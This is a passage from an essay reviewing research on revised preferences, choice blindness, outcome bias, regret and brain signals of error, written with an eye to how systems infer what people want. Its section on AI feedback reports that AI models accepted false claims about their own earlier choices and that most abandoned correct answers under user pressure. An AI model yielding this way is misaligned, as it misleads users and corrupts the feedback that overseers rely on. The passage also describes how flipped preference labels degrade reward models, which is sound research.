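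Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite of each rule to measure the pressure to go along with any rule people were shown. For instance, under one opposite rule, people who chose A over B and B over C should choose C over A. Only about 10% of people selected rules like this. When they broke an opposite rule, they dropped it 35% of the time and changed their gambles to fit it 20% of the time. People who had selected both a rule and its opposite changed their gambles in 40% of conflicts with the standard rule, compared with 19% of conflicts with the opposite. This suggests that people do prefer the sensible rules, but some will change their choices to fit even the opposite ones.

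The online version of the experiment is more worrying. Nielsen and Rehbeck recruited 500 people and tested only the independence axiom and its opposite. People still selected the axiom more often (75% to 25%). But when they had broken a rule they selected, they changed their gambles to fit it 31% of the time, whether the rule was the axiom or its opposite. They also dropped the two rules at nearly the same rate. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that online participants paid less attention. That may be right, though they also offer the short online version for other researchers to add to their own studies, and its revisions do not distinguish a good rule from a silly one.

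The online participants also took a test of how well they resist obvious but wrong answers. Those who scored below average changed their gambles to fit the axiom about twice as often as they dropped it (36% against 17%). Those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either. People who changed their gambles first clicked after 28 seconds on average, compared with 41 seconds for those who dropped the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that a quick response can be a sign of a strong preference. It can also mean that someone is deferring to the axiom without much thought. The better reasoners were more willing to drop the axiom, which is not what we would expect if careful reflection were the main reason for revising.

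Benjamin and colleagues also object that an abstract rule looks simple and appealing, and nothing on the screen reminds people why they might want to break it. In the Allais problem, a person who gives up a certain $500,000 and then draws ticket 1 will regret it bitterly, and they may reasonably want to avoid that feeling. The earlier experiments gave people such reasons in writing. The opposite rules are no substitute for these reasons, because nobody has a good reason to follow them. Here regret is a reason to break the rule, whereas Armstrong used it as a sign that someone had chosen badly.

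### Retirement gambles

Benjamin and colleagues avoided stating the rules. They asked 596 Cornell students to choose between imaginary retirement investments and described the same choice in different ways. The students had to assume they would have no other money to live on after age 65.

In one example, two plans each gave a 25% chance of $52,000 a year. The safer plan also gave a 50% chance of $150,000 and a 25% chance of $108,000, while the riskier plan gave a 25% chance of $225,000 and a 50% chance of $108,000. One screen listed these overall chances, and another showed the plans as a tree with two successive rounds of chance. The amounts and probabilities were the same on both screens, so by the standard rules a student should choose the same plan each time. About 26% of the students who attended both sessions initially chose differently on such pairs of screens.

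The researchers then put two conflicting answers side by side and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices. Students who thought the choices should match could change either answer. They revised 46.0% of their inconsistent pairs towards consistency. The study had two sessions, two to four weeks apart, and 237 students attended both. Over the two sessions, inconsistencies fell from 22.4% of possible cases to 8.4%, and circular preferences from 38.1% of possible cases to 5.3%.

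The researchers also asked students to reconsider pairs of answers that already agreed. Students changed only 1.9% of these, so they were not changing their answers just because they were asked to reconsider. But this check doesn't measure the pressure to look consistent, because these pairs contained no contradiction to be embarrassed about. When two answers did conflict, the screen told students that they had chosen one plan in one question "but" the other plan in another. Benjamin and colleagues later regretted using the word "but" and giving matching options the same letters, which hinted at the consistent answer. They suggest that future experiments ask people whether they want to change a revised choice back.

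Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman ran an experiment that put less pressure on people. Participants made 25 risky choices twice and could then revise some of them, without anyone pointing out contradictions. The average score rose from 0.676 to 0.761 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the standard theory, so people do move towards the theory's rules when nobody mentions them, but not very far.

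The second session of the Cornell experiment offers another way to tell whether students were discovering what they wanted or just tidying up their answers. A student could give consistent answers in July and a different set of consistent answers in August. If revision brings people closer to a lasting preference, their revised choices should agree across the two sessions more than their first choices did. Agreement did rise, but only from 68.1% to 72.2%. Even among students who saw the same amounts of money both times, more than a fifth of the final choices differed. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that students were moving towards the same preferences. I would draw a weaker conclusion, because the students' choices became much more consistent within a session but only slightly more stable between sessions.

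When students revised an inconsistent pair of choices, they said in 45.7% of their answers that they had made a mistake the first time, and in 38.4% that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both as support for the rules, because they think deliberation helped the second group understand their preferences better. But students who said their wants had changed did not say their earlier choice was a mistake, so if we take the answers literally, students attributed fewer than half of their revisions to mistakes. Their explanations may also be unreliable, since people sometimes defend choices they did not make.

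Students did not give up every inconsistency. Some chose differently between two later investments depending on whether they had first turned down a safe option. By the standard rules, an option they no longer have shouldn't matter. The rate of these inconsistencies was 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that some people really do care about what they gave up. They tested one model of this, which predicted that students would take more risk after turning down the safe option. Instead, roughly equal numbers became more and less cautious.

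### Did reconsidering make people bolder?

A financial adviser would want to know whether to recommend a different investment once people have corrected their choices. The students' choices drifted towards the riskier plans as they revised them, but Benjamin and colleagues found no systematic change in their estimates of the students' average underlying risk aversion. The variance of the random error in the students' choices fell by about 70%.

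These results are compatible because of the gambles the students faced. Suppose a student would always take the riskier plan if they never slipped. Every slip then makes them look more cautious, and removing the slips makes them look bolder, even though their attitude to risk hasn't changed. The estimates suggest that many of the students were like this. On the usual scale of risk aversion, where 0 means indifference to risk, a typical student scored about 0.67, and anyone below about 1.6 would prefer the riskier plan even in the gambles where it appealed least to cautious people.

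The explanation depends on a model that assumes people's real preferences obey the standard theory, so it can't also be evidence that they do. Benjamin (2022), in an abstract also titled *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, reported that the revised choices of 601 students showed less risk aversion. The fuller analysis supports this as a description of the students' choices, but not as a finding about what they wanted. Kimball (2020), in the blog post *Dan Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball*, reports that describing two risks together or separately changed individual students' choices, but had little systematic effect on how cautious they were.

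The researchers also hoped to find one way of describing the gambles that would predict students' choices after reflection, so that an adviser could use that description and skip the long review. The researchers found no such description, and students did not tend to revise towards their answers to the simpler-looking questions.

### Better off, as judged by whom?

Many economists care about these experiments because they want to help people avoid mistakes without overruling their values. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the "nudge", a change in how options are presented that steers people without forbidding anything. They aim to make people better off "as judged by themselves". In their example, cafeteria customers tend to take whatever is displayed most prominently. The director has to put something at the front, so she might as well choose the food that would do customers the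 most good.

Thaler and Sunstein describe a bad decision as one that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. No actual customer meets that description, so somebody has to work out what such a customer would choose, even though Thaler and Sunstein's standard sounds like an instruction to ask the customers. Nielsen and Rehbeck, by contrast, had participants with ordinary limitations judge their own choices.

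Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more formal method. They separate the options a person chooses between from conditions that a planner considers irrelevant, such as where the food is on the counter. The planner should respect a preference for one option over another if it holds under all those conditions, but has no ranking to follow if the preference changes with them. To leave fewer pairs of options unranked, Bernheim and Rangel would discard "suspect" choices, those made under conditions that impaired the person's ability to pay attention, process information or carry out their intentions.

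This method requires someone to decide which of a person's inconsistent choices is suspect, and it does not leave that decision to the person. Infante and colleagues describe a study in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Workers were more likely to choose something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, than after lunch. For a worker who switches in this way, Bernheim and Rangel's first rule gives no ranking of apples and Mars bars. The second rule gives one if hunger impairs people's judgement about next week's snack. But perhaps a full stomach makes people forget how much they enjoy a Mars bar, in which case the choice made after lunch is the suspect one. For the smoker, the decision is whether to discard the choices made during a craving or the resolutions made just after a cigarette.

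Other economists would correct people's answers by formula. Infante and colleagues discuss a proposal for how a doctor could choose a treatment for an unconscious patient from the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The doctor would estimate how strongly the patient overweights losses and misjudges probabilities, then replace those numbers with the ones from the standard theory. This may be the best anyone can do for a patient who can't answer, but the patient never gets to say whether their fear of losses was a bias or something they cared about.

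### The rational agent inside

Infante and colleagues object that all these methods assume an inner rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. On this model, economists can recover the agent's consistent preferences by removing the shell's biases. Nobody has explained how this agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent. Economists describe it only as free of the errors that psychologists have found in people.

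Infante and colleagues ask the reader to imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. Joe is more likely to take the cream cake if it is at the front of the counter, and they ask whether the same would be true of SuperReasoner. He knows everything about cake and can resist it if he has a reason to. But if he has no strong reason to choose either way, he might still take the cake when it catches his eye, without making an error of reasoning.

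They make a similar point with the endowment effect, people's reluctance to part with what they have just received. In one experiment, students who had received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Even if the difference is a bias, it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. Similarly, the axiom required Savage to change one of his choices in the Allais problem but didn't determine which. He switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, but switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 would also have made his choices consistent.

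Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy companies sell an identical product under complicated tariffs, customers who overpay have made a mistake, because everyone can agree that a lower price is better. But even in cases that look like this, people don't always want to correct their choice. Benjamin and colleagues cite a study in which researchers helped older Americans find the cheapest insurance plan for their prescriptions, but few of them wanted to switch. Some said a relative had chosen their plan, and others were satisfied with it and feared the new one would be worse in some way they hadn't foreseen.

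The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends the idea of corrected preferences without assuming an inner agent. Benjamin and colleagues report his view that a corrected preference is an account of what matters most to a real person, who can accept or dispute it. This describes the experiments better than the search for an inner agent does, because Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants could reject the rule as well as the choice, and the students in Benjamin and colleagues' study could insist that two situations were different.

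Hausman's defence works best when people clearly see what went wrong, such as when they have answered the same question in two different ways and want to fix it. It is less helpful for the student who says the questions changed what they wanted. That student now accepts a new account of their preferences, but it may not have been true when they made the first choice. Benjamin and colleagues assume that people get closer to their real preferences as they deliberate more and make fewer errors. They acknowledge that this may not hold, since better conditions for choosing don't necessarily lead to a better choice. They suggest testing this assumption by checking whether people later make real investments that match their revised answers, which would at least show that the revisions lasted outside the laboratory.

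## Choice blindness and biased hindsight

The people in those experiments reviewed gambles that nobody had played yet. Outside a laboratory, people usually judge a choice from memory, after learning the outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, describe a young man who is offered either $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. He takes the gamble and wins nothing.

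The gamble pays 0.8 × $300 = $240 on average, so it was a sound bet for anyone who doesn't much mind the risk. Suppose the man now says he made a mistake. A system that relies on people to identify their own mistakes would conclude that he really wanted the $200, though he might have been happy with the same decision if he had won.

### Swapped photographs

A person's verdict on a choice is useful only if they know which choice they made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to test whether people do. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For some pairs, the experimenter laid the photographs face down, slid the chosen one across the table and asked the person to explain their choice. In three pairs, he had hidden a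 copy of the other face behind the chosen photograph. He slid that copy across instead, covering the real choice with his sleeve, so the person picked up the face they had rejected.

People noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. The total was no more than 26% even after counting every other sign of detection, including what people said in an interview afterwards. They noticed swaps no more often when the two faces looked very different, but somewhat more often when they had unlimited time to choose. They explained swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as real ones, and some people praised features found only in the face they had rejected. Johansson and colleagues called this effect choice blindness.

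Some explanations still reflected the original choice. One participant, holding a picture of a solemn woman, said they had chosen her because she smiled. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that the interviews had ruled out the possibility that others noticed the swap but were too polite to mention it. It is also reasonable not to check for swaps because, as Johansson and colleagues point out, people who reach for a beer hardly ever end up holding a glass of milk.

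### Altered opinions

Few people care much which of two strangers they find more attractive, but *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tried a similar trick with moral issues. Its paper questionnaire reversed some of people's answers before they explained them. People noticed between a third and a half of the reversals at the time, according to a summary in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), and some of those who didn't notice then defended the opposite of their original answer.

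*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment run during a close general election in Sweden. The researchers asked people how they meant to vote and surveyed them on the issues dividing the left and right coalitions. They then used sleight of hand to alter the replies so that each person appeared to belong to the opposite camp. They asked people to explain the altered replies, showed them a summary of their score, and asked again how they would vote. People detected no more than 22% of the alterations, and their voting intentions shifted.

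*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), which used political statements in Argentina, did not find that shift in how people intended to vote. Participants were also less confident about altered replies than about real ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. So a system that asked people how sure they were might catch some false records that they had missed.

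It is less clear how long a false answer keeps affecting people. *Depolarizing American voters* (2020) reports that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to competing candidates, "at least momentarily". The feedback was flattering, and the researchers suspect that people might have reacted differently if it had called them "wishy-washy". Wu also cites an experiment in which people who had accepted a swapped face carried the false preference into later choices, which shows that the effect can last beyond the trick itself.

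People also make the reverse error. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), participants reached the outcome they wanted through a wrong movement, then rejected it with very high confidence. Their later preferences also changed. This is a particular problem for anyone who relies on people's own judgments of their mistakes, because the participants reported a mistake when they had got what they wanted.

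Suppose a system's records wrongly show that the young man took the $200. If the system asks him why, he may explain that he has always liked a sure thing. The system would then have his endorsement as evidence for a false record. If it then offered him only safe choices, he might come to agree with its description of him.

### Choice blindness in feedback for AI

Wu ran a version of the photograph experiment on the kind of task that AI companies use to collect feedback. Fifty people recruited online each picked the better AI answer in 20 pairs. After four of the pairs, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that labeled it as their choice, and asked for their reasons. Participants did not detect 91% of the 200 swaps.

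One participant had chosen an answer about why people call Lucifer the morning star, which correctly mentioned Venus. The next page showed the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet. The participant praised that answer for its specific and accurate information.

This case is not typical. Only 21% of the explanations clearly drew on the swapped answer, while 34.5% fitted the answer the person had really chosen and 35.5% were too vague to tell. Nine people who never objected during the task described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu also cites pupil measurements suggesting that some people register a swap without reporting it. People therefore left a false record uncorrected much more often than they adopted the opinion it attributed to them.

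Wu then tested how false records affect the training of reward models, which are programs that learn from people's choices to score AI answers. Wu reversed a random share of the choices in a public dataset. Reversing about 16% of them halved the average gap between the scores of the better and worse answers for a small model, and reversing 33% did the same for a larger one. The damage barely showed in the usual accuracy test, where accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the choices were reversed. Reversing choices between nearly equal answers did far more harm than reversing choices where one answer was clearly better.

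But in ordinary labelling nobody swaps the answers, and the company keeps the first click, which is the person's real choice. The 91% is therefore not an estimate of how many training labels are wrong. Wu also acknowledges that the experiment's page differed from those that professional raters use. The result is more worrying for a system that shows people a summary of what they said and asks them to confirm it, as any scheme based on endorsement would probably have to do.

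Replacing people with AI judges would bring other problems. Wu told 15 AI models, most of them small or old by late 2026 standards, that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4% to 33%. DeepSeek-R1 was among the nine when it could reread its own reasons, but it accepted the claim in 52% of trials when its first reply contained only its choice. When a user correctly stated a model's choice but urged it to reconsider, the typical model gave in on 91% of trials.

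### Judging a bet by its result

Even someone who remembers a choice perfectly may judge it by its result. Baron and Hershey asked 40 people to rate the thinking behind the young man's decision on a scale from −30 to 30. The instructions said that a fair roulette wheel determined the result and that the raters knew everything relevant that he knew.

| His choice | What the gamble paid, or would have paid | Average rating |
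|---|---|---|
| Gamble | $300 | 7.5 |
| Gamble | Nothing | −6.5 |
| Sure $200 | $300 | 9.3 |
| Sure $200 | Nothing | 15.1 |

The raters preferred the safe choice, which is a reasonable attitude to risk. But they also showed outcome bias, because the result of the wheel spin moved their rating of his thinking when he gambled by 14 points, and it should have made no difference. They even rated the man who kept the $200 higher when the gamble he had refused would have lost.

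If 1,000 people with identical values take the bet, about 200 of them will lose. Suppose the losers call the bet a mistake and the winners don't. A system that takes these judgments at face value will infer that the two groups have different values. If it then steers the losers towards the sure $200 whenever such a choice comes up, each will end up with $40 less per choice on average. If the system followed one person through many such bets, it would infer that he wants to gamble only when he is about to win, and it couldn't act on that preference without knowing the outcome in advance.

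Results can be fair evidence about a decision. If all we know about an operation is that the patient died, we can reasonably suspect that somebody decided badly, and a gambler who doesn't know the odds can learn them by losing. Baron and Hershey tested whether people give results more weight than they deserve. They asked 111 students to imagine a classmate choosing between two decks of cards for them both, with $20 each for drawing a red card. One deck was half red, and the mix in the other was unknown. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red one. Switching makes more sense after drawing a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has few red ones, than after drawing a red card. So the classmate who lost the first draw made the better decision by switching. Yet among students whose classmate lost both times, 12 became less willing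 to let the classmate choose again and 3 became more willing. Among those whose classmate won, 13 became more willing and 1 less.

None of these people were judging their own decisions, a case Baron and Hershey said they had not tested. Lewis and Simmons (2020) cite later studies in which people showed outcome bias about their own decisions, including laboratory investments, hurricane evacuations and basketball coaches' choice of players.

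The main effect has held up well. Baron and Hershey's first experiment had only 20 participants, who judged medical decisions such as whether to perform an operation for chest pain that kills 8% of patients. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave that case to 692 people online and told each person about only one result. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the decision to operate 1.78 on average when the patient survived and 0.68 when he died.

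Reminding the losing gambler that he had an 80% chance of winning might correct hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that a result was more predictable than it was. But it would probably not stop him from judging the bet by its result, which is outcome bias. Baron and Hershey's raters showed outcome bias even with the odds in front of them, and Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch conclude in *Looking back on the London Olympics* that the two biases are independent effects.

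### What people regret later

Much of the evidence that regrets shift over time, from actions to failures to act, comes from Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec. *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets* (Richardson and Gilovich, 2023) describes one of Gilovich and Medvec's 1994 studies, of 32 people at bus stops and laundromats in Ithaca, New York. Each person thought of the action and the failure to act that they most regretted from the past week, and said which bothered them more. They also did this for their whole lives, and the order of the two periods varied from person to person. The action bothered 53% of people more when they considered the past week, but only 16% when they considered their whole lives.

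Larger studies have given mixed results. *Revisiting the temporal pattern of regret in action and inaction* (Yeung, 2021) repeated four of the 1994 studies with 988 people online. Three replicated, with smaller effects, but the one about people's own regrets did not. Richardson and Gilovich collected cards from 2,600 visitors to a science museum in Chicago. Of those who thought about the last few days, 58% said an action bothered them more, compared with 51% of those who thought about their whole lives. This drop was in the predicted direction but much smaller than the original drop from 53% to 16%. Richardson and Gilovich suggest that many visitors were too young to have long-term regrets. *What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets* (2016) found that adults reported more lifetime regrets about failing to act, but that their regrets about actions were slightly more intense. It found no sign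 that either kind changed in intensity over time.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued that people's long-term regrets about inaction are mostly wistful and don't trouble them much. *Varieties of regret* records his work with Gilovich and Medvec on their disagreement, in which they found considerable common ground. A system that gave a wistful regret the same weight as one that keeps someone awake at night would misjudge what matters to that person.

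If the shift is real, the young man might curse his lost bet this week and, at seventy, regret having gambled so little. A system would infer that he was cautious if it asked him this week, but bold if it waited. Gilovich and Medvec suggest that the worries that held people back seem less compelling as time passes, and that people exaggerate how well the other path would have gone. The older man may have realised that his fears were silly, or he may have forgotten that he had rent to pay, and his regret would be the same in either case.

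### What people expect to regret

People also make choices by predicting what they will regret. In *Looking forward to looking backward* (Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues, 2004), subway riders predicted that they would feel much more regret if they just missed a train than if they missed it by a lot. Riders who had just missed one felt less of this extra regret than others predicted. Students who narrowly lost a contest showed the same pattern. The researchers concluded that people who make sacrifices to avoid regret may not need that protection.

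The young man's gamble is worth $40 more on average than the sure prize, and he has a 20% chance of losing. He should therefore refuse it if losing would feel worse than losing a further $200, because 0.2 × $200 = $40. Suppose he expects it to feel as bad as losing $250. The gamble is then worth 240 − 0.2 × 250 = $190 to him, and he takes the $200. If losing would in fact feel only as bad as losing $100, the gamble was worth $220 and the insurance cost him $20, but a system that trusted his prediction would still approve of his choice.

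But people don't always overestimate their regret. Fernandez-Duque and Landers (2008), in *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined*, noticed that losers in the 2004 contest had received a consolation prize, which may have cheered them up. They ran a similar game without one, in which students arranged household goods by price in two ways and bet on one arrangement. Students who learned that their other arrangement had been right marked their regret at 146 on a 225-millimetre line, while those who only imagined this marked it at 104. In a card game afterwards, 78% of the real losers refused an extra risk, compared with 33% of those who had imagined losing.

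That result depends partly on which participants are included. The researchers excluded twelve students in the group that narrowly lost because they suspected a trick. Those students' regret averaged 95, so including them would lower the group's average to about 125. *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect* (2007) found that people overestimated their regret about a failed negotiation but slightly underestimated it about their course marks, so subtracting a fixed amount from a person's predictions would not correct them.

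### Not seeing one's own bias

A person who knew about these errors could try to allow for them, but people tend to see bias in others more readily than in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. In their first experiment, Baron and Hershey asked eight participants whether they ought to take results into account. Four said that they had not done so, yet all four had rated decisions higher when they turned out well. The group is tiny, and the researchers did not ask how biased participants thought other people were, so the result shows only the failure to see one's own bias. That failure is the part that matters here, because if the young man sincerely reports that losing has nothing to do with his verdict on the bet, a system that believes him will leave the error in place.

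### Repairs

The simplest way to keep luck out of the young man's verdict is to ask for it before the wheel spins. Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals could do this, since they ask about imagined situations. But the man would then have to predict his feelings, and his prediction would be subject to the errors just described. Lewis and Simmons add that how people expect to judge a decision later influences the decision itself. If he knows he will blame himself for losing, he may choose the $200 for that reason, so the bias will have affected his choice even before the spin. Asking early also leaves out what people learn from experience. A smoker who wishes they had never started knows things about addiction that they didn't know at sixteen.

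Asking several times helps with passing moods, because random errors tend to cancel out, but it doesn't correct errors that all point the same way. The answers may also not be independent. Many of Baron and Hershey's first participants said they remembered their earlier rating of a decision and repeated it when the same decision came up with a different result. A system could use this comparison deliberately, by asking the young man what he would have thought of his bet if it had won and then asking him to explain the difference. Wu suggests other changes to how companies collect feedback, such as checking people's choices for consistency and asking them to state their criteria before they choose. A reason written down at the time of the choice would also give the system something to compare with a false record.

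Finally, a system could rely on people's wish to be free of bias. Seven of the eight participants whom Baron and Hershey questioned said that results should not affect their ratings, and the eighth was unsure. This is a meta-preference about how to judge, and a system that followed it would remove the effect of luck from their ratings, but it would still have to decide what the rating should have been. For the gamble, the midpoint between the winning and losing ratings is 0.5, which is almost neutral. Weighting the two ratings by the chances of winning and losing gives (0.8 × 7.5) + (0.2 × −6.5) = 4.7, a mild approval. The participants' wish to be unbiased doesn't show which figure is closer to the right rating, and neither does the experiment, because no group rated the gamble without knowing the result.

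Many people don't have this wish. Only 44 of the people in the study by Aiyer and colleagues said that results should not count, and even they rated the operation higher when it succeeded (1.71 against 0.96). The rest were neutral or thought that results should count. Perhaps the earlier students saw the problem more clearly because they had judged the same decisions with both results. But a system that removed outcome bias from everyone's judgements would overrule what most people in Aiyer's study said about how to judge.

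The system could ask whether they had good grounds for saying it. Aiyer and colleagues found that people who had read about a successful operation thought results should count for more (4.44 on a five-point scale) than those who had read about a failed one (4.20). The difference is small, but it means the result had influenced people's opinion of how much results should count. If the system asked them to correct that opinion too, it would have no reason to think the correction was free of the same bias.

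## Signals of regret and error in the brain

Polite people hide their regrets, and people in the choice blindness experiments defended choices they never made. If the brain responds to a mistake before the person describes it, an observer could try to measure that response instead of relying on what the person says. Armstrong suggested looking for signs of genuine regret in the brain and body, and Ku assumes a complete model of the brain. Neuroscientists have found several responses that occur when people evaluate their own choices, but these carry much less information than a sentence such as "I wish I didn't want this".

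### Patients who felt no regret

Psychologists distinguish regret from disappointment. A gambler feels disappointment when the bet they chose could have paid more, and regret when a bet they turned down would have paid more.

*The Involvement of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in the Experience of Regret* (Camille, Coricelli and colleagues, 2004) tested whether regret depends on the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the brain just above the eyes. The study compared 18 healthy people with five patients who had damage there. Participants repeatedly chose one of two wheels of fortune, on which they could win or lose 50 or 200 units of money. Sometimes they saw only the result of their own wheel, and sometimes they saw both results. They then rated how they felt, from −50 to 50.

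Healthy people felt bad about losing 50 when the other wheel won 200, but hardly minded the same loss when the other wheel lost 200. Even winning 50 could make them unhappy if the other wheel had won more. The patients were happier when they won than when they lost, but the other wheel's result did not affect how they felt. Their skin, which sweats slightly during strong emotion, did not react to it either. The experimenter checked that they had registered both results, so they had not overlooked the other wheel. Three patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes showed normal regret. These groups are tiny, but the agreement between ratings and skin responses suggests that healthy people felt the regret they reported.

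The healthy participants also learned to avoid choices they might regret. They won 367 units on average, while the patients, who followed expected value without trying to avoid regret, lost 110. But the researchers had set up the game so that the wheel with the higher expected value won less often than the other, so these results are weak evidence that regret identifies bad decisions. Someone could pick the wheel with the higher expected value, lose, and feel regret. Avoiding regret helped in this game, but the regret was a response to results, like the young man's verdict on his lost bet.

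A person who shows no regret may still be able to judge a choice. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of studies of brain damage, patients with prefrontal damage came up with fewer thoughts than other people about what might have been. The difference disappeared when researchers guided the patients with specific questions. An observer who waited for a spontaneous signal would miss judgements that a question could bring out.

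*Modulating OFC Activity With tDCS Alters Regret About Human Decision-Making* reports a causal link between regret and the left orbitofrontal cortex, which the researchers stimulated with a weak electric current through the scalp. This is useful evidence about where regret comes from, but it also suggests that Armstrong's regret-minimiser, if it aimed to reduce a brain signal of regret, could act on the brain and leave the person's choices as bad as before.

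### Regret as a difference in winnings

Coricelli, Critchley and colleagues (2005), in *Regret and its avoidance*, scanned 15 healthy people during a similar game. People chose a gamble in half the trials, and a computer chose for them in the rest. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to rewards, differed between wins and losses only when people had chosen for themselves.

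The researchers calculated regret with a formula:

regret = result of the rejected gamble − result of the chosen gamble

Someone who lost 50 while the other gamble won 200 had a regret of 200 − (−50) = 250. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, the hippocampus and the middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex rose with this number. Disappointment correlated with activity in other regions, including a part of the brainstem involved in pain. The separation isn't complete, since *Decision-Making Dysfunctions of Counterfactuals in Depression* describes a study in which both emotions activated two of the same regions. People also avoided regret more as the gambling game went on, and the orbitofrontal cortex became active again, along with the amygdala, just before they chose.

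But the participants rated their feelings only in a practice session before the scan, and during the scan the formula served as a proxy for what they felt. It assigns the same value, 250, to a person who thinks they made a stupid bet and to one who thinks they made a good bet but had bad luck. An observer can't easily infer a person's feelings from the scan either. Coricelli and colleagues point out that several other studies linked activity in the same part of the orbitofrontal cortex to receiving rewards, so activity there could mean that the person is pleased.

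### Rats that passed up a better offer

The neuroscientists Adam Steiner and David Redish looked for regret in animals that can't report it. For *Behavioral and neurophysiological correlates of regret* (2014), they had four rats run round a loop of four feeders in hour-long sessions. Each feeder had a different flavour of food, and a tone signalled how long the rat would have to wait for it. Each rat had a fairly stable limit on how long it would wait for each flavour, and usually skipped longer waits.

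Sometimes a rat skipped a good offer and then met a bad one. A rat that would normally wait up to 18 seconds for cherry, for example, passed up an 8-second wait and then found that banana would take 25 seconds. Rats in this situation tended to look back towards the feeder they had skipped, and cells in the orbitofrontal cortex and ventral striatum fired much as they did when the rat was arriving at that feeder. This activity matched the moment of choice better than the taste of the missed food, so it seems to concern what the rat had done. The rats were also more likely to accept the bad offer, and then spent about 15 seconds over the food instead of the usual 25. They did not respond this way when the bad offer followed a good one they had taken or another bad one they had rightly skipped.

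Even with these impressive controls, Steiner and Redish needed a rule for deciding when a rat had made a mistake. They treated its usual behaviour as its preference and exceptions as errors. This normative assumption is reasonable for a rat choosing between cherry and banana, but if a smoker buys a packet almost every day, the same rule would count the one day they didn't buy any as the mistake.

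The outward signs of regret seen in rats do not carry over to people. *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation* describes a human version of the task in which participants who had skipped a good offer were less likely to accept the bad one that followed, and less likely to pause over it. Rats also changed their behavior after a missed opportunity, but in the opposite direction.

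### A tenth of a second after a slip

A much faster response follows simple slips. Suppose someone has to press the left key for one letter and the right key for another, and presses the wrong one. Within about a tenth of a second, electrodes on the scalp record a dip in voltage over the front and middle of the head, called the error-related negativity. The dip occurs without feedback from the experimenter and too early for the person to have made up an excuse.

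However, the response marks a mismatch between what the person did and what they were trying to do. A smoker who reaches for their usual brand and picks up the wrong packet might well produce it. If they pick up the right packet, there is no slip to detect, even if they call the purchase a mistake that evening. Frankfurt's unwilling addict could prepare his dose without making any such slip. The response depends on whether an action fits the goal the person is pursuing, and the addict objects to the goal itself.

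The brain also responds when a choice conflicts with a preference, but people may deal with that conflict by changing the preference. *Neural Mechanisms of Cognitive Dissonance (Revised)* found that after choosing between items, people tended to lower their opinion of the one they had rejected. In earlier work that it reviews, activity in the posterior medial frontal cortex predicted how much people's preferences would shift, and disrupting that region with magnetic pulses after the choice reduced the shift. A sign of conflict might therefore mean that someone is about to admit a mistake or change their preferences to fit it.

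### Confidence and changes of mind

Doubt about a choice comes closer to a self-judged mistake, and people can feel it before they know the outcome. In De Martino, Fleming and colleagues' *Confidence in value-based choice* (2013), 20 hungry people chose between pairs of snacks while in a brain scanner and rated how confident they were that they had picked the better one. Afterwards they bid for each snack under rules that rewarded honest bids. Their choices agreed with their bids more often when they were confident. Each pair appeared twice, and people reversed 14.7% of their choices the second time. They had been much less confident in those choices the first time.

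The researchers explain this by modelling the choice as a race. Evidence for each snack builds up unevenly until one snack reaches a threshold and wins, and confidence is the size of the winner's lead. If the threshold is 100, crisps might beat chocolate 100 to 95 one time and 100 to 40 another. The person chooses crisps both times but should feel much surer the second time. This would explain why the gap between a person's two bids accounted for only about 18% of the variation in their confidence.

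Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, rose with both the gap in value and the person's confidence. A region higher up and further to the right tracked confidence alone. The two regions were more closely coordinated in people whose confidence better predicted their accuracy. Folke, Jacobsen and colleagues (2017) found in *Explicit representation of confidence informs future value-based decisions* that low confidence predicted changes of mind, especially in people who reported their confidence more accurately.

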